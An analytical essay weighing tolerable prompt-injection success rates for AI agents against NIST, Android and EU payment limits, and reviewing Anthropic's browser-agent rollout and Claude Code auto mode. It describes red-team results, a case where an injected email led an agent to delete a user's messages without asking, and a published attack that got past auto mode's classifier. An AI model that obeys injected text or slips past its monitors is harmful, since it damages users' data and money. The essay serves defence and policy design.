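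A third view is that an agent's benefits can justify its losses. People accept some fraud in return for the convenience of email and payment cards. If the email assistant saves each of its 10,000 users $1,000 worth of time a year, withholding it would forgo $10 million in benefits, a hundred times the tolerated loss. A fair comparison would count only the harm that the assistant adds, because some of the losses would have happened without it. The emails that Barracuda described, for example, contained a conventional trap for the human reader as well as hidden instructions.

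Taken literally, though, this reasoning permits far too high a success rate. At $500 per success and 36,500 attacks, losses would not exceed the $10 million benefit until the success rate reached 55%, and the number of attacks would almost certainly rise if more than half of them worked. A large overall benefit also doesn't justify leaving out a cheap safeguard, so the developer has to compare the agent with a safer version of it as well as with no agent.

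Defenders of the cost-benefit view can answer part of the objection about who pays. A yearly fee of $10 from each user would cover expected losses of $100,000 and let the developer repay every victim in full. But one $5 million event would take 50 years of fees to cover, and repayment can't restore the privacy of a leaked message.

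## How other fields set numbers for attackers

Login systems, fingerprint readers and card payments all face deliberate attackers, and all are subject to published limits on how often attacks may succeed or how much fraud is acceptable. These limits range from one in a million to one in five, so there is no usual figure for an agent developer to copy. The reasons they differ show what else has to be in place before a given rate is tolerable.

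### Guessing a password or code

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security standards for federal agencies. Its standard for encryption hardware and software, FIPS 140-2, limited an intruder's chance of guessing a way in. The chance of success had to be less than 1 in 1,000,000 for a single random attempt and less than 1 in 100,000 for all the attempts that fit into one minute combined.

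The one-minute limit makes manufacturers consider how an attacker would retry. Juniper's *Understanding FIPS Authentication Methods* describes network equipment that makes a user wait longer after each failed login, which allows at most seven attempts a minute. But an attacker can disconnect after the fourth failure and reconnect to get the shorter waits again, so Juniper assumes about nine attempts a minute. Against a long random password, the attacker's chance of success at that rate is still far below both limits.

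NIST planned to move FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list after September 21, 2026. The replacement, FIPS 140-3, builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. Schaffer (2020), in *CMVP Approved Authentication Mechanisms*, supplements that standard's authentication requirements and tells manufacturers to use NIST's general login rules as a framework, but adds no numerical limit on guessing. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists the latest changes to the FIPS 140-3 guidance, dated November 20, 2026, and none of them concerns guessing limits.

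NIST's current login rules are in SP 800-63B-4, a volume of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). Its chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* limits the number of failed attempts as well as their pace. After at most 100 consecutive failures on an account, the service must disable the password or code generator involved until the user registers it again.

A total cap makes a large difference to a patient attacker. Suppose a secret has a million equally likely values and never changes. An attacker who makes ten guesses a minute, right at the edge of the FIPS 140-2 limits, and never repeats one has these chances:

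| Time spent guessing | No total cap | Cap of 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 day | 1.4% | 0.01% |
| 30 days | 43% | 0.01% |
| 70 days | 100% | 0.01% |

If each attempt has at most a probability p of success, the chance that any of k attempts succeeds is at most k × p. With a cap of 100 attempts and a p of one in a million, the whole attack has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. This bound holds even if the attempts aren't independent.

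NIST says it chose a cap of 100 failed attempts to balance the chance of a correct guess against the need to recover accounts after a lockout. A cap of ten would cut an attacker's chance tenfold but lock out more people who mistype. Agencies may lower the cap but not raise it.

The bound also depends on when the count of failed attempts restarts. NIST recommends ignoring earlier failures once the user logs in successfully. If a user logs in every day, an attacker could make 99 guesses between logins, or about 36,000 a year, which gives about a 3.5% chance of guessing a six-digit code that keeps changing. However, when a service sends a code to the user's phone, NIST requires that requesting a new code not reset the count.

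The cap applies to each account, so it limits the risk to any one user but not the attacker's total gains. An attacker who makes 100 guesses at each of 10,000 accounts can expect one success.

The calculation also assumes that all values are equally likely, which is false for passwords that people choose. If 1% of users pick one of the 100 most common passwords, an attacker who tries those 100 has a 1% chance against a random account, a hundred times the figure in the table. NIST therefore requires services to reject common and leaked passwords. This blocklist and the cap on guesses would each be much weaker without the other. The list should be long enough to cover the guesses an attacker is likely to make before reaching the cap, and NIST sees little benefit in making it much longer.

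None of these numbers covers an attacker who tricks the user into typing a code on a fake website and immediately passes it to the real one. NIST sets no percentage for this attack, a form of phishing. It counts a login method as phishing-resistant only if the method prevents an impostor site from obtaining a usable login "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant" (the user). Methods that cryptographically tie the login to the real site can qualify, but codes that people type in never do, however hard they are to guess. NIST requires phishing resistance at its highest assurance level.

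Prompt injection is more like phishing than guessing, because in both the attacker gets someone or something with legitimate access to act on a false message. If an agent relies on its model's vigilance to recognise hostile text, then by NIST's reasoning a lower attack success rate would not be enough for the most sensitive uses. The developer would have to make the harmful action impossible even when the model is fooled.

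### Fooling a fingerprint or face sensor

A biometric system compares a new reading of a finger or face with a stored one and accepts it if the two are similar enough. NIST allows a system to accept a stranger who makes no effort to imitate the user at most once in 10,000 attempts. It recommends an acceptance rate below 7% for attackers who present an imitation, such as a moulded fingerprint. It thus tolerates a rate for deliberate attacks up to 700 times the rate for strangers.

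The limit for strangers applies separately to each demographic group, including groups defined by sex and skin tone where these affect accuracy. A system that does well on average still fails if it confuses members of one group too often. An agent developer could apply a permitted attack success rate to each kind of task, so that strong results on most kinds don't hide a weak result on one.

NIST also caps biometric attempts. A system that meets NIST's requirements for detecting fakes may allow ten failures in a row. It must then impose a wait of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and must turn off biometric login after 100 failures. For other systems, the limits are five and 50.

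At a success rate of 1 in 10,000 per attempt, a stranger has at most a 1% chance of succeeding over 100 attempts. At a 7% success rate, the retry formula gives an attacker a 52% chance within ten attempts and more than 99.9% within 100, with only about 45 minutes of enforced waiting. The true average chance is probably lower, because a fake that has failed several times is likely to keep failing. But the cap offers little protection against someone with a good fake.

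NIST can tolerate a 7% attack success rate because such attacks are hard to repeat on other people. It allows biometrics only in combination with a physical device, so an attacker needs each victim's device and a copy of that victim's finger or face. It also recommends comparing biometric readings on the user's own device, because a central system creates more potential for large-scale attacks.

Google's rules for Android phones tie a sensor's powers to its spoof acceptance rate, the share of presented fakes that it accepts. The version for Android 11, released in 2020, has three classes:

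| Class | Spoof acceptance rate | What the sensor may authorise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (strong) | up to 7% | Unlocking the phone, approving actions in apps, and releasing cryptographic keys that apps such as banking apps can use |
| 2 (weak) | above 7%, up to 20% | Unlocking the phone and approving actions in apps, but not releasing keys |
| 1 (convenience) | above 20% | Unlocking the phone only |

Google revises these rules with new versions of Android, so the figures for newer phones may differ.

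To measure the rate, testers try different fakes to find the one that works best on that sensor. They then present it many times and count how often the sensor accepts it. The rate therefore reflects what a prepared attacker can achieve, so it is closer to the success rate of a refined injection than to an average over hundreds of mediocre attacks.

A limit as high as 7% is also easy to check. By the rule of three, about 43 independent attempts without a success are enough to support it. Testers can't make thousands of fake fingers, so a much stricter limit might be impossible to verify.

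### Skipping a security check on card payments

EU rules generally require people who pay online to prove their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a phone. This is called strong customer authentication. It prevents fraud, but some customers give up before they finish. Regulation 2018/389 lets a payment provider skip the check on payments that look low-risk if its overall fraud rate is low enough. For card payments, the limit depends on the size of the payment:

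| Largest payment without the check | Highest fraud rate | Payment size × fraud rate |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 |

The last column shows the average fraud per payment if every payment were the largest its tier allows. It is similar for the first two tiers and lower for the third. Like the previous section's formula for a permitted rate, the regulation requires a lower rate when each success causes a larger loss, but for the third tier it lowers the rate more than the formula would. Providers can't use this exemption for payments above €500.

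The thresholds in the table come from the 2018 regulation. In 2023 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive behind it with a new payment services regulation, so a provider has to check which rules currently apply.

A provider calculates its fraud rate by dividing the value of fraudulent online card payments by the value of all its online card payments during a quarter. Most payments are honest purchases, so the fraud rate can be far below the attack success rate. Suppose fraudsters try to take €1 for every €100 of payments, and the provider stops 90% of the attempts by value. Its fraud rate is about 0.1%, low enough for the €100 tier, although the attackers get 10% of the money they try to take.

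The fraud rate also depends on how often attackers try. If the fraudsters in this example doubled their attempts, the rate would rise to about 0.2% and the provider would no longer qualify, even though its defences were as good as before. A provider has to stop using the exemption if its rate stays above the limit for two consecutive quarters. The provider doesn't need to forecast exposure, which is the least certain input when a developer calculates a permitted rate for an agent. The disadvantage is that the rule takes effect only after customers have been defrauded.

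### What makes the numbers usable

Each field has an agreed way to determine the rate, and each limits how much an attacker can gain:

| | How the rate is determined | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Login codes | Arithmetic, from the number of possible codes | 100 consecutive failures per account |
| Biometrics | Laboratory attacks with fakes | The need for the victim's device, and a cap on failures |
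| Card payments | Records of past fraud | A ceiling on the payment |

The rules also set consequences for failure. A code generator stops working after too many wrong guesses, a weaker sensor can't release keys for a banking app, and a provider with too much fraud has to restore the full check. Google's and the EU's rules have intermediate steps, so a product that misses the strictest limit can still be useful with fewer powers.

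The permitted rate is highest where attacks are hardest to repeat. Guessing a code takes almost no effort and can be done from anywhere, so NIST allows only a tiny chance of success. Using a fake finger takes preparation and physical access for each victim, so 7% may be acceptable. An injection in an email is much closer to a guessed code in how easily an attacker can repeat it.

Measured rates for agents fall between the two. In Anthropic's browser test, attacks on Opus 4.8 with the strongest safeguards succeeded in 0.08% of attempts. That is far below 7%, but it is 800 times the FIPS 140-2 limit for one attempt and eight times the 1 in 10,000 chance that NIST's cap leaves an attacker who uses all 100 guesses at a six-digit code. A developer couldn't match that 1 in 10,000 chance by capping attempts, because a single attempt would already exceed it.

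### Counting attempts on an agent

A failed login leaves a clear record that someone tried to enter a particular account with the wrong password. Injecting text requires no login, and if the model ignores the text, there may be no sign of the attack.

A cap therefore limits only the attempts that a filter detects. Suppose an assistant restricts itself after ten detected injections, but its filter detects only one failed attempt in five. An attacker can then make about 50 attempts on average before reaching the cap. If each has a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker's chance of succeeding is about 5%, compared with 1% if the filter detected everything. The true figure could be higher, since text that gets past the filter may also be more likely to work on the model.

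NIST's cap doesn't require the service to know who is guessing, because it counts failures against the account under attack, even if they come from a hundred computers. An agent's provider could likewise count all the hostile messages that reach one user, whoever sent them, which would limit a persistent attack on a particular company's assistant.

It would also let anyone who can send email disable the assistant by sending ten obvious injections. Login systems have the same weakness, and NIST permits extra measures that make it harder for attackers to lock out legitimate users. NIST's biometric rules suggest a milder response, which is to switch to another login method if one is available. After too many hostile emails, an assistant could keep summarising messages but ask the user before sending anything.

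When an agent asks the user for approval, attackers can retry against the user too. NIST no longer accepts a login method in which users compare two codes and press a button to approve, after attackers sent people so many requests that some approved one just to make them stop. Under the current rules, the user has to transfer a code between two devices, and services should limit how many requests they send. A user who sees dozens of approval requests from an agent every day might also stop reading them, so the approval step needs its own test.

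Counting failed attempts by victim doesn't help against an injection on a public web page, where each user may see only one. The provider has to link the attempts by their wording or source to recognise a single campaign, and an attacker can vary both. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a service can't always tell which requests serve the same attacker, even with a complete record of them. However, they studied malicious users who split up forbidden tasks, not injections.

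### When one success leads to another

An attacker who tries 100 codes on each of 10,000 accounts expects one success, which doesn't help with the other accounts because each has its own secret. But agents from one provider can all share the same weakness, so a cap that protects each user separately gives much weaker protection to all of them together.

A cap on live attempts also doesn't limit an attacker's private search for a working injection. Passcodes don't have this problem, because attackers learn nothing about anyone else's passcode by guessing their own. Someone trying to fool a fingerprint sensor can buy the same model of phone as the victim's and improve a fake fingerprint at home, but then has to get hold of each victim's phone.

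Biometric testers account for an attacker's preparation by finding the most effective fake before they start counting, and red-teamers could do the same with injections. But their tests can't provide the certainty of a six-digit code, which has exactly a million possible values, because nobody can list all the texts that might take over an agent. Sensor tests have a similar gap, since somebody may invent a better material for fake fingers after the test, but attackers have far more choice of words than of materials. The permitted rate should therefore come with a date and a requirement to test again.

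NIST has a category for login methods whose protection is expected to weaken, which currently contains only codes sent over the public telephone network. Organisations that use these methods have to assess and accept the risk, tell users about it, offer at least one alternative and plan for when the method is no longer acceptable. NIST requires the notice and the alternative because users bear part of the risk without being able to judge it. The same duties would suit an agent whose safeguards work today only because attackers haven't found a better wording, since its users can also bear part of a risk they are unable to judge.

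### Rates that depend on who notices

A payment provider can measure fraud because many victims report it. A fraudulent payment appears on the cardholder's statement, and the cardholder has a reason to dispute it. The victim of a hijacked agent may never notice the attack, and so may never report it.

Missed cases always lower the measured rate. A payment provider with a true fraud rate of 0.1% that discovered only a tenth of the fraud would report 0.01% and qualify for the €500 tier instead of the €100 tier. Under a similar rule, an agent developer could lower its reported hijack rate by investigating less. The rule would have to specify how the developer looks for hijacks as well as how many are allowed.

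Testers can estimate the share of hijacks that investigators find by staging harmless ones on test accounts, without telling the investigators, and counting how many they notice. Real attackers may hide their work better than the testers do, so a count of hijacks corrected with this estimate could still be too low.

Fraud limits also take effect slowly. Waiting for two bad quarters may be acceptable when losses build up over thousands of separate card payments, but not when one injection can reach most of an agent's users at once. A developer could use a quarterly rate to decide whether an agent keeps its powers, but not to stop an attack in progress.

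## How two agent products were released on measured rates

Anthropic measured how often attacks succeeded against two of its agents and then argued that the results justified wider use, whereas NIST and the EU set limits first and left companies to meet them. It opened a browser agent to more people in stages, publishing lower attack success rates along the way. In its coding agent, Claude Code, it replaced most requests for the user's approval with an automatic check, because the check caught more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's tests.

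### The browser agent's first users

On August 26, 2025, Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan a Chrome extension that lets Claude read pages, click links and fill in forms. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes red-team tests with 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attack success rate was 23.6% without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one test before Anthropic added the safeguards, the agent deleted the user's messages without asking after reading an email that claimed the security team wanted mailboxes cleaned up.

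Anthropic wanted the rates "much closer to zero" before it made the extension more widely available, but it did not set a specific target. It pointed out that the 11.2% rate was lower than the rate for its existing computer-use feature.

Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such an agent was wise without completely reliable protection. The pilot's conditions made the rate less alarming than it sounds. Anthropic looked for testers without safety-critical set-ups, blocked financial sites, and had the agent ask before it bought, published or shared anything personal. It measured the 11.2% in a mode where the agent asks far less often. The requests therefore lowered the risk mainly for users who read them carefully instead of approving everything.

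The dates below come mostly from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*.

| Date | Who gained access | Rate in Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% |
| September 16 | 10,000 Max subscribers | None |
| September 29 | The rest of the Max waiting list | None |
| November 24 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% with Opus 4.5 |
| December 18 | All paid plans | None |
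| 2026 | General release | 0% to 0.3% on a harder test |

The first expansion multiplied the number of users by ten in three weeks. If each user faced one targeted attack a year, a success rate of 11.2% would mean 112 successful attacks a year among 1,000 users and 1,120 among 10,000. To keep the total at 112, Anthropic would have had to cut the rate to about 1.1% by mid-September. It may have had better results by then, but the release notes list only new features.

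### One configuration, two very different rates

In November, Anthropic tested the extension with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. It tested the August and November safeguards against the same attacker, so readers can see where the improvement came from.

| Model | No safeguards | August safeguards | November safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
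| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the safeguards. They cut the rate for Sonnet 4 from 10.7% to 2.0%, and moving to the newer Opus 4.5 lowered it only to 1.4%. Users could also choose Haiku 4.5, which was faster but had a rate of 2.4%. Anthropic wrote that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk". On the same day, it made the agent available to more users and gave it more freedom, letting users approve a plan once and leave the agent to carry it out without further requests.

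For the 2026 release, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the original test succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without safeguards. Anthropic therefore retired that test and used stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. In the new test, 16.7% of the attacks that reached the model succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the November safeguards. A company with a 2% limit would have approved that combination in November 2025 based on the 1.4% result, then found that its rate on the harder test was about eight times the limit.

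The two results aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic turned on extended reasoning and changed its judge in the later test. But the safeguards were clearly much less effective against the stronger attacks. In November, they stopped more than 80% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.5. In the later test, they lowered the attack success rate only from 17.6% to 16.7%. With newer safeguards, no attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5.

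None of these announcements included a number the agent had to reach before the next expansion. With the general release, the extension also began approving its own actions using the mechanism from Claude Code's auto mode, though users can turn this off.

### From no checks to an average user

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file edit and shell command. Anthropic first offered auto mode as a research preview on its Team plan and, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presented it as a safer alternative to a setting that skips all permission checks.

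According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those in its project without a check. For riskier actions, such as most shell commands, a classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at more length about anything it would block. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages or files the agent has read, so hostile text in them can't reach it directly. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to consult the user.

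In an early test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

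Anthropic wrote that whether 17% is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". It considered auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who reviewed every action carefully.

By August, Anthropic was using a different comparison. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it asks whether auto mode is at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts" and reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure. On August 14, Hall reported in *PSA* (2026) that the new default had taken effect for Pro, Max and Team subscribers.

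### The evidence Anthropic published

In the most direct comparison, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned permission requests. They rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%.

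Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed. Having a tester review the commands auto mode allowed would therefore have caught six of the 116 it missed, or about 5%. That is well below the testers' overall catch rate, so the commands auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

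These percentages would give the relative risk per session only if Anthropic's systems flagged both kinds of session at the same rate. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, there would be 6.3 harmful sessions per 10,000 with manual approval and 7.2 with auto mode. People who chose auto mode before it became the default may also have used it for different work.

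Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and when Apollo retested it, the share of attacks it missed had fallen from 12% to 7%. That figure includes attacks Anthropic had seen while strengthening it. The classifier also improved on attacks Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of those it had previously missed, though it let through about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on these attacks had also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%. Apollo didn't test human reviewers, so its results don't show whether auto mode is safer than a person.

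Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. If all attempts at a scenario have the same outcome, these results can only put an upper bound of about 4% on the share of such scenarios in which the attack would succeed. In the equivalent mode of OpenAI's Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

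The Claude models did almost as well without permission checks. Their average attack success rate was 0.09%, or two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. There were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent, so the test is good evidence about the models but weak evidence about auto mode. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to auto mode.

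### An attack aimed at auto mode

On August 26, less than two weeks after the change, Rehberger published his attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. He tested three variants five times each. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, their success rates ranged from 60% to 80%, which means 10 or 11 of the 15 runs succeeded. Even with so few runs, a true average success rate below a third is very unlikely.

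Earlier that summer, Willison had heard Anthropic's Cat Wu say that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Rehberger's result shows that a clean test provides little evidence about attacks it didn't include. He described his rates as representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. They don't estimate how often ordinary attacks succeed, because he started counting only after he had found an approach that worked.

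The Next Web reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called auto mode a convenience that relies on a best-effort check and can't guarantee security. The August announcement also said that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and it advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A system can be safer than an average user and still fail most of the time against a skilled attacker, if an average user would also fail.

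Nobody has reported trying Rehberger's attack on people who approve each action. The sandbox that Willison (2026) and Rehberger recommend would limit the damage whether a person or a classifier approved the action.

### Would people approve by habit?

Anthropic's case holds only if people approve dangerous requests out of habit, agents encounter about as much danger under either arrangement, and attackers target both in the same way.

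Anthropic notes that users approve 97% of permission requests. This alone is weak evidence that they approve out of habit, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, perhaps because they read plans more closely than permission requests, or only because plans contain more to object to.

The experiment with paid testers is better evidence, especially because the testers became less careful over time. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a study of human review of coding agents, argues that asking about more actions can make an agent less safe because of the same kind of fatigue. That supports asking people less often, but it is also a reason to compare auto mode with a system that asks only about the most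 serious actions, rather than with one that asks about nearly everything, as Anthropic did.

The testers also had no code of their own at stake. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely the practitioners examined requests depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. A developer whose own database was at risk might well reject more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

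Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one kind. The share was 36% for access to the internet and outside services, and 21% for reading passwords and other secrets. These figures are self-reported, and people may not notice their own habits. Among developers who checked most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some actions without close review. Developers of safety-critical systems reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven kinds.

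*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found much higher rates of rejection among people who don't write software. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately stopped about 60% of the unwanted ones. An automated reviewer stopped about 54%, but the difference could be due to chance in groups of this size.

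Participants in the study were probably more alert because they had judged examples of similar actions beforehand and because more than a third of the actions they then saw were unwanted, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's automated reviewer was also a different system from auto mode. The results don't contradict Anthropic's, but they show that the human baseline can range from 5% to 60%, depending on the requests and how many came before.

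For some users, the baseline is no permission checks at all. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. Auto mode would have given these users a check.

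However, the new default did least to reach the users with the most to gain from auto mode. Anthropic automatically moved people to auto mode if they had never chosen a setting, and many of them had been approving requests by hand. People who had chosen a different default might see an invitation to switch, and those with a pinned default saw no change. The users with the most to gain therefore had to choose auto mode themselves, while some careful reviewers would have to notice the change and opt out.

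### Does exposure stay the same?

Auto mode is meant to let agents work for longer without a person, so they may meet more danger than before. Suppose a person lets through a share h of dangerous actions and the automatic check lets through a share a. Auto mode then reduces harm only if the number of dangerous actions grows by less than a factor of

h / a

| Evidence | Let through by people | Let through by the check | Break-even growth in exposure |
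|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid testers | 86.4% | 11.0% | 7.8 times |
| Yan's participants | 40% | 46% | 0.9 times |
| Rehberger's attack, if people always approved it | 100% | 60% to 80% | 1.25 to 1.7 times |

If Anthropic's experiment represents real use, auto mode has a large margin over human approval. Agents could attempt almost eight times as many dangerous actions in auto mode before more got through than with a person approving them. Against Rehberger's attack, auto mode would let more through than even a person who approves everything once exposure grew by 25% to 67%. Automated review had no margin in Yan's study.

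Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). If dangerous actions increased by the same proportion, auto mode would still be safer by a comfortable margin, based on the testers' results. But the number of pull requests is a poor measure of how much hostile text an agent encounters. The robotics company Nuro uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight. An agent that reads web pages for eight hours can encounter far more hostile text than one that stops at its first permission request because nobody is there to approve it.

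Unattended work also removes forms of oversight that Anthropic's experiment didn't count. Of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary, and 34% cited a risky command about to run as a particular reason to do so. Someone who approves a bad command by habit may still notice the result a minute later and stop the agent, but not when the agent is running unattended overnight.

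The limit on consecutive blocks offers some protection. If a hijacked agent kept trying different harmful commands and each had an independent 11% chance of getting through, it would have about a 30% chance of succeeding before the third block stopped it. The true chance could be lower, because a classifier that has blocked one version of an action will probably block similar ones.

Readers can't tell from customers' reports how much danger their agents face. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an analysis at the payroll company Gusto, where auto mode blocked something in roughly 10% of sessions, and cites this as a sign that the classifier is useful. False alarms could produce the same figure. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate from Anthropic's early test, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block.

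### Do attackers treat people and classifiers alike?

Anthropic's experiment used the same commands for the testers and for auto mode, so the comparison was fair for commands that nobody had designed to fool either. But a real attacker can choose a method that suits the defence.

An attacker can practise fooling a classifier in private. Anthropic ships much of its classifier's instructions as a fixed template. Organisations can add their own rules and list the systems they trust, but users who keep the standard settings share one policy, so a method that gets past it on the attacker's computer has a good chance of getting past it on theirs. A single deceptive request is less likely to fool every person, because people differ in their knowledge and attention.

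An attacker could also get a user to approve a harmful action by burying it among dozens of routine requests, or by writing a command that few users would understand. The file-damage study found 31 reports in which the approval request gave the user too little information about what the command would do. Fatigue doesn't affect a classifier, and in Anthropic's experiment the classifier's block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

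Which weakness matters more depends on what attackers choose to study. While most users approved actions by hand, an attacker had little reason to spend weeks on auto mode. Making it the default raised the reward for defeating it. Rehberger is the only attacker in the published evidence who set out to defeat auto mode as it shipped, and his success rates are far higher than those in Anthropic's tests. Data from May and June can't show how auto mode will perform once other attackers try to defeat it too.

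### A baseline that can fall

Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a permission request, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. If users keep giving up their own checks, the average user will catch fewer attacks. Auto mode could then miss more attacks than it does today and still meet Anthropic's standard, which compares it with the average user.

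The average also hides the users whom the change would make less safe. If nine users in ten catch 5% of dangerous commands and the tenth catches 95%, together they catch 14%, close to the result in Anthropic's experiment. Auto mode, which catches 89%, would be a great improvement for the nine, but for the tenth it would more than double the share of dangerous commands that get through, from 5% to 11%.

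Anthropic has since extended auto mode beyond the people it studied. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The company noted that the data in its August article covered only Claude Code. Many users of the other apps approve emails and purchases rather than shell commands, and the article includes no experiment comparing auto mode with their judgement.

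## What a release rule should contain

In a release rule, the developer states before testing which results will allow, restrict or stop a deployment. Once the product is finished, a developer can usually find a reason to discount a bad result, such as that the attacker was unrealistic or the scenario was harmless. Anthropic widened access to its browser agent five times without publishing what test result would have stopped it from doing so.

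### A rule for an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a developer writes this rule for an agent that pays companies' invoices:

> The agent may send up to $5,000 of a customer's money to new payees before a person has to approve more. This permission applies only if testing shows, with 95% confidence, that an adaptive attacker can divert money within ten attempts in at most 1% of scenarios. The attacker knows the agent's tools and safeguards and has practised on a copy of the product. The permission lapses after 90 days, when the model, tools or safeguards change, or when investigators confirm two diverted payments in one month.

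The rule limits one harm, diverted money, because a general attack success rate would count a stolen payment and a mislabelled email equally. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests measuring a harm by the agent's "maximum completed effect", the worst outcome it can produce before somebody else has to make an independent decision. Here, that is the loss of $5,000. The agent also reads confidential invoices, so leaks need a separate limit. In OpenAI's example, an agent reads customer records and drafts replies that a person approves. The approval controls what the agent sends, but the agent has already read the records, and the data could still leave by other routes.

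The attack budget stops a developer from passing the test by choosing a weak attacker. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concluded from its first experiments on agent hijacking that tests need to be adaptive. The budget should also state how much computing time or skilled work goes into preparing the attacker, because longer training alone greatly raised the Shade attacker's success rate.

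Testers should base the number of attempts on the deployment. If a filter detects one hostile invoice in five, and the agent stops paying new payees after two detections, an attacker gets about ten attempts on average. Testers then count a scenario as broken if any of the ten succeeds. This measures success within ten attempts without relying on the retry formula.

Suppose the limit is 1% and the attacker breaks 3 of 300 independent scenarios. The measured rate is exactly 1%, but the agent fails because the 95% upper bound is 2.6%. A rule based on the measured rate would reward small tests, because an agent with a true rate of 2.6% has a 45% chance of no successful attacks in 30 scenarios. Using the upper bound gives the developer a reason to test more. An agent with a true rate of 0.25% has only a 47% chance of passing with 300 scenarios, where one successful attack means failure, but an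 89% chance with 1,000.

A developer who retests every 90 days gets about four chances a year to pass by luck. To keep the combined risk near 5%, each test would need a confidence level of 98.75%, which raises the number of scenarios needed for a clean pass from 300 to about 440.

An agent that misses the limit can still be useful with less power, as with Android's classes of fingerprint sensor. Suppose the developer expects 2,000 attackers a year, each making up to ten attempts on one customer, and tolerates $100,000 in losses. The permitted-rate formula gives these tiers:

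| Upper bound on scenarios broken | What the agent may do without approval |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | Send up to $5,000 in total to new payees |
| Above 1%, up to 5% | Send up to $1,000 in total to new payees |
| Above 5% | Prepare payments for a person to send |

Tiers also make a bad result easier to accept, because it costs the developer a feature and not the whole product.

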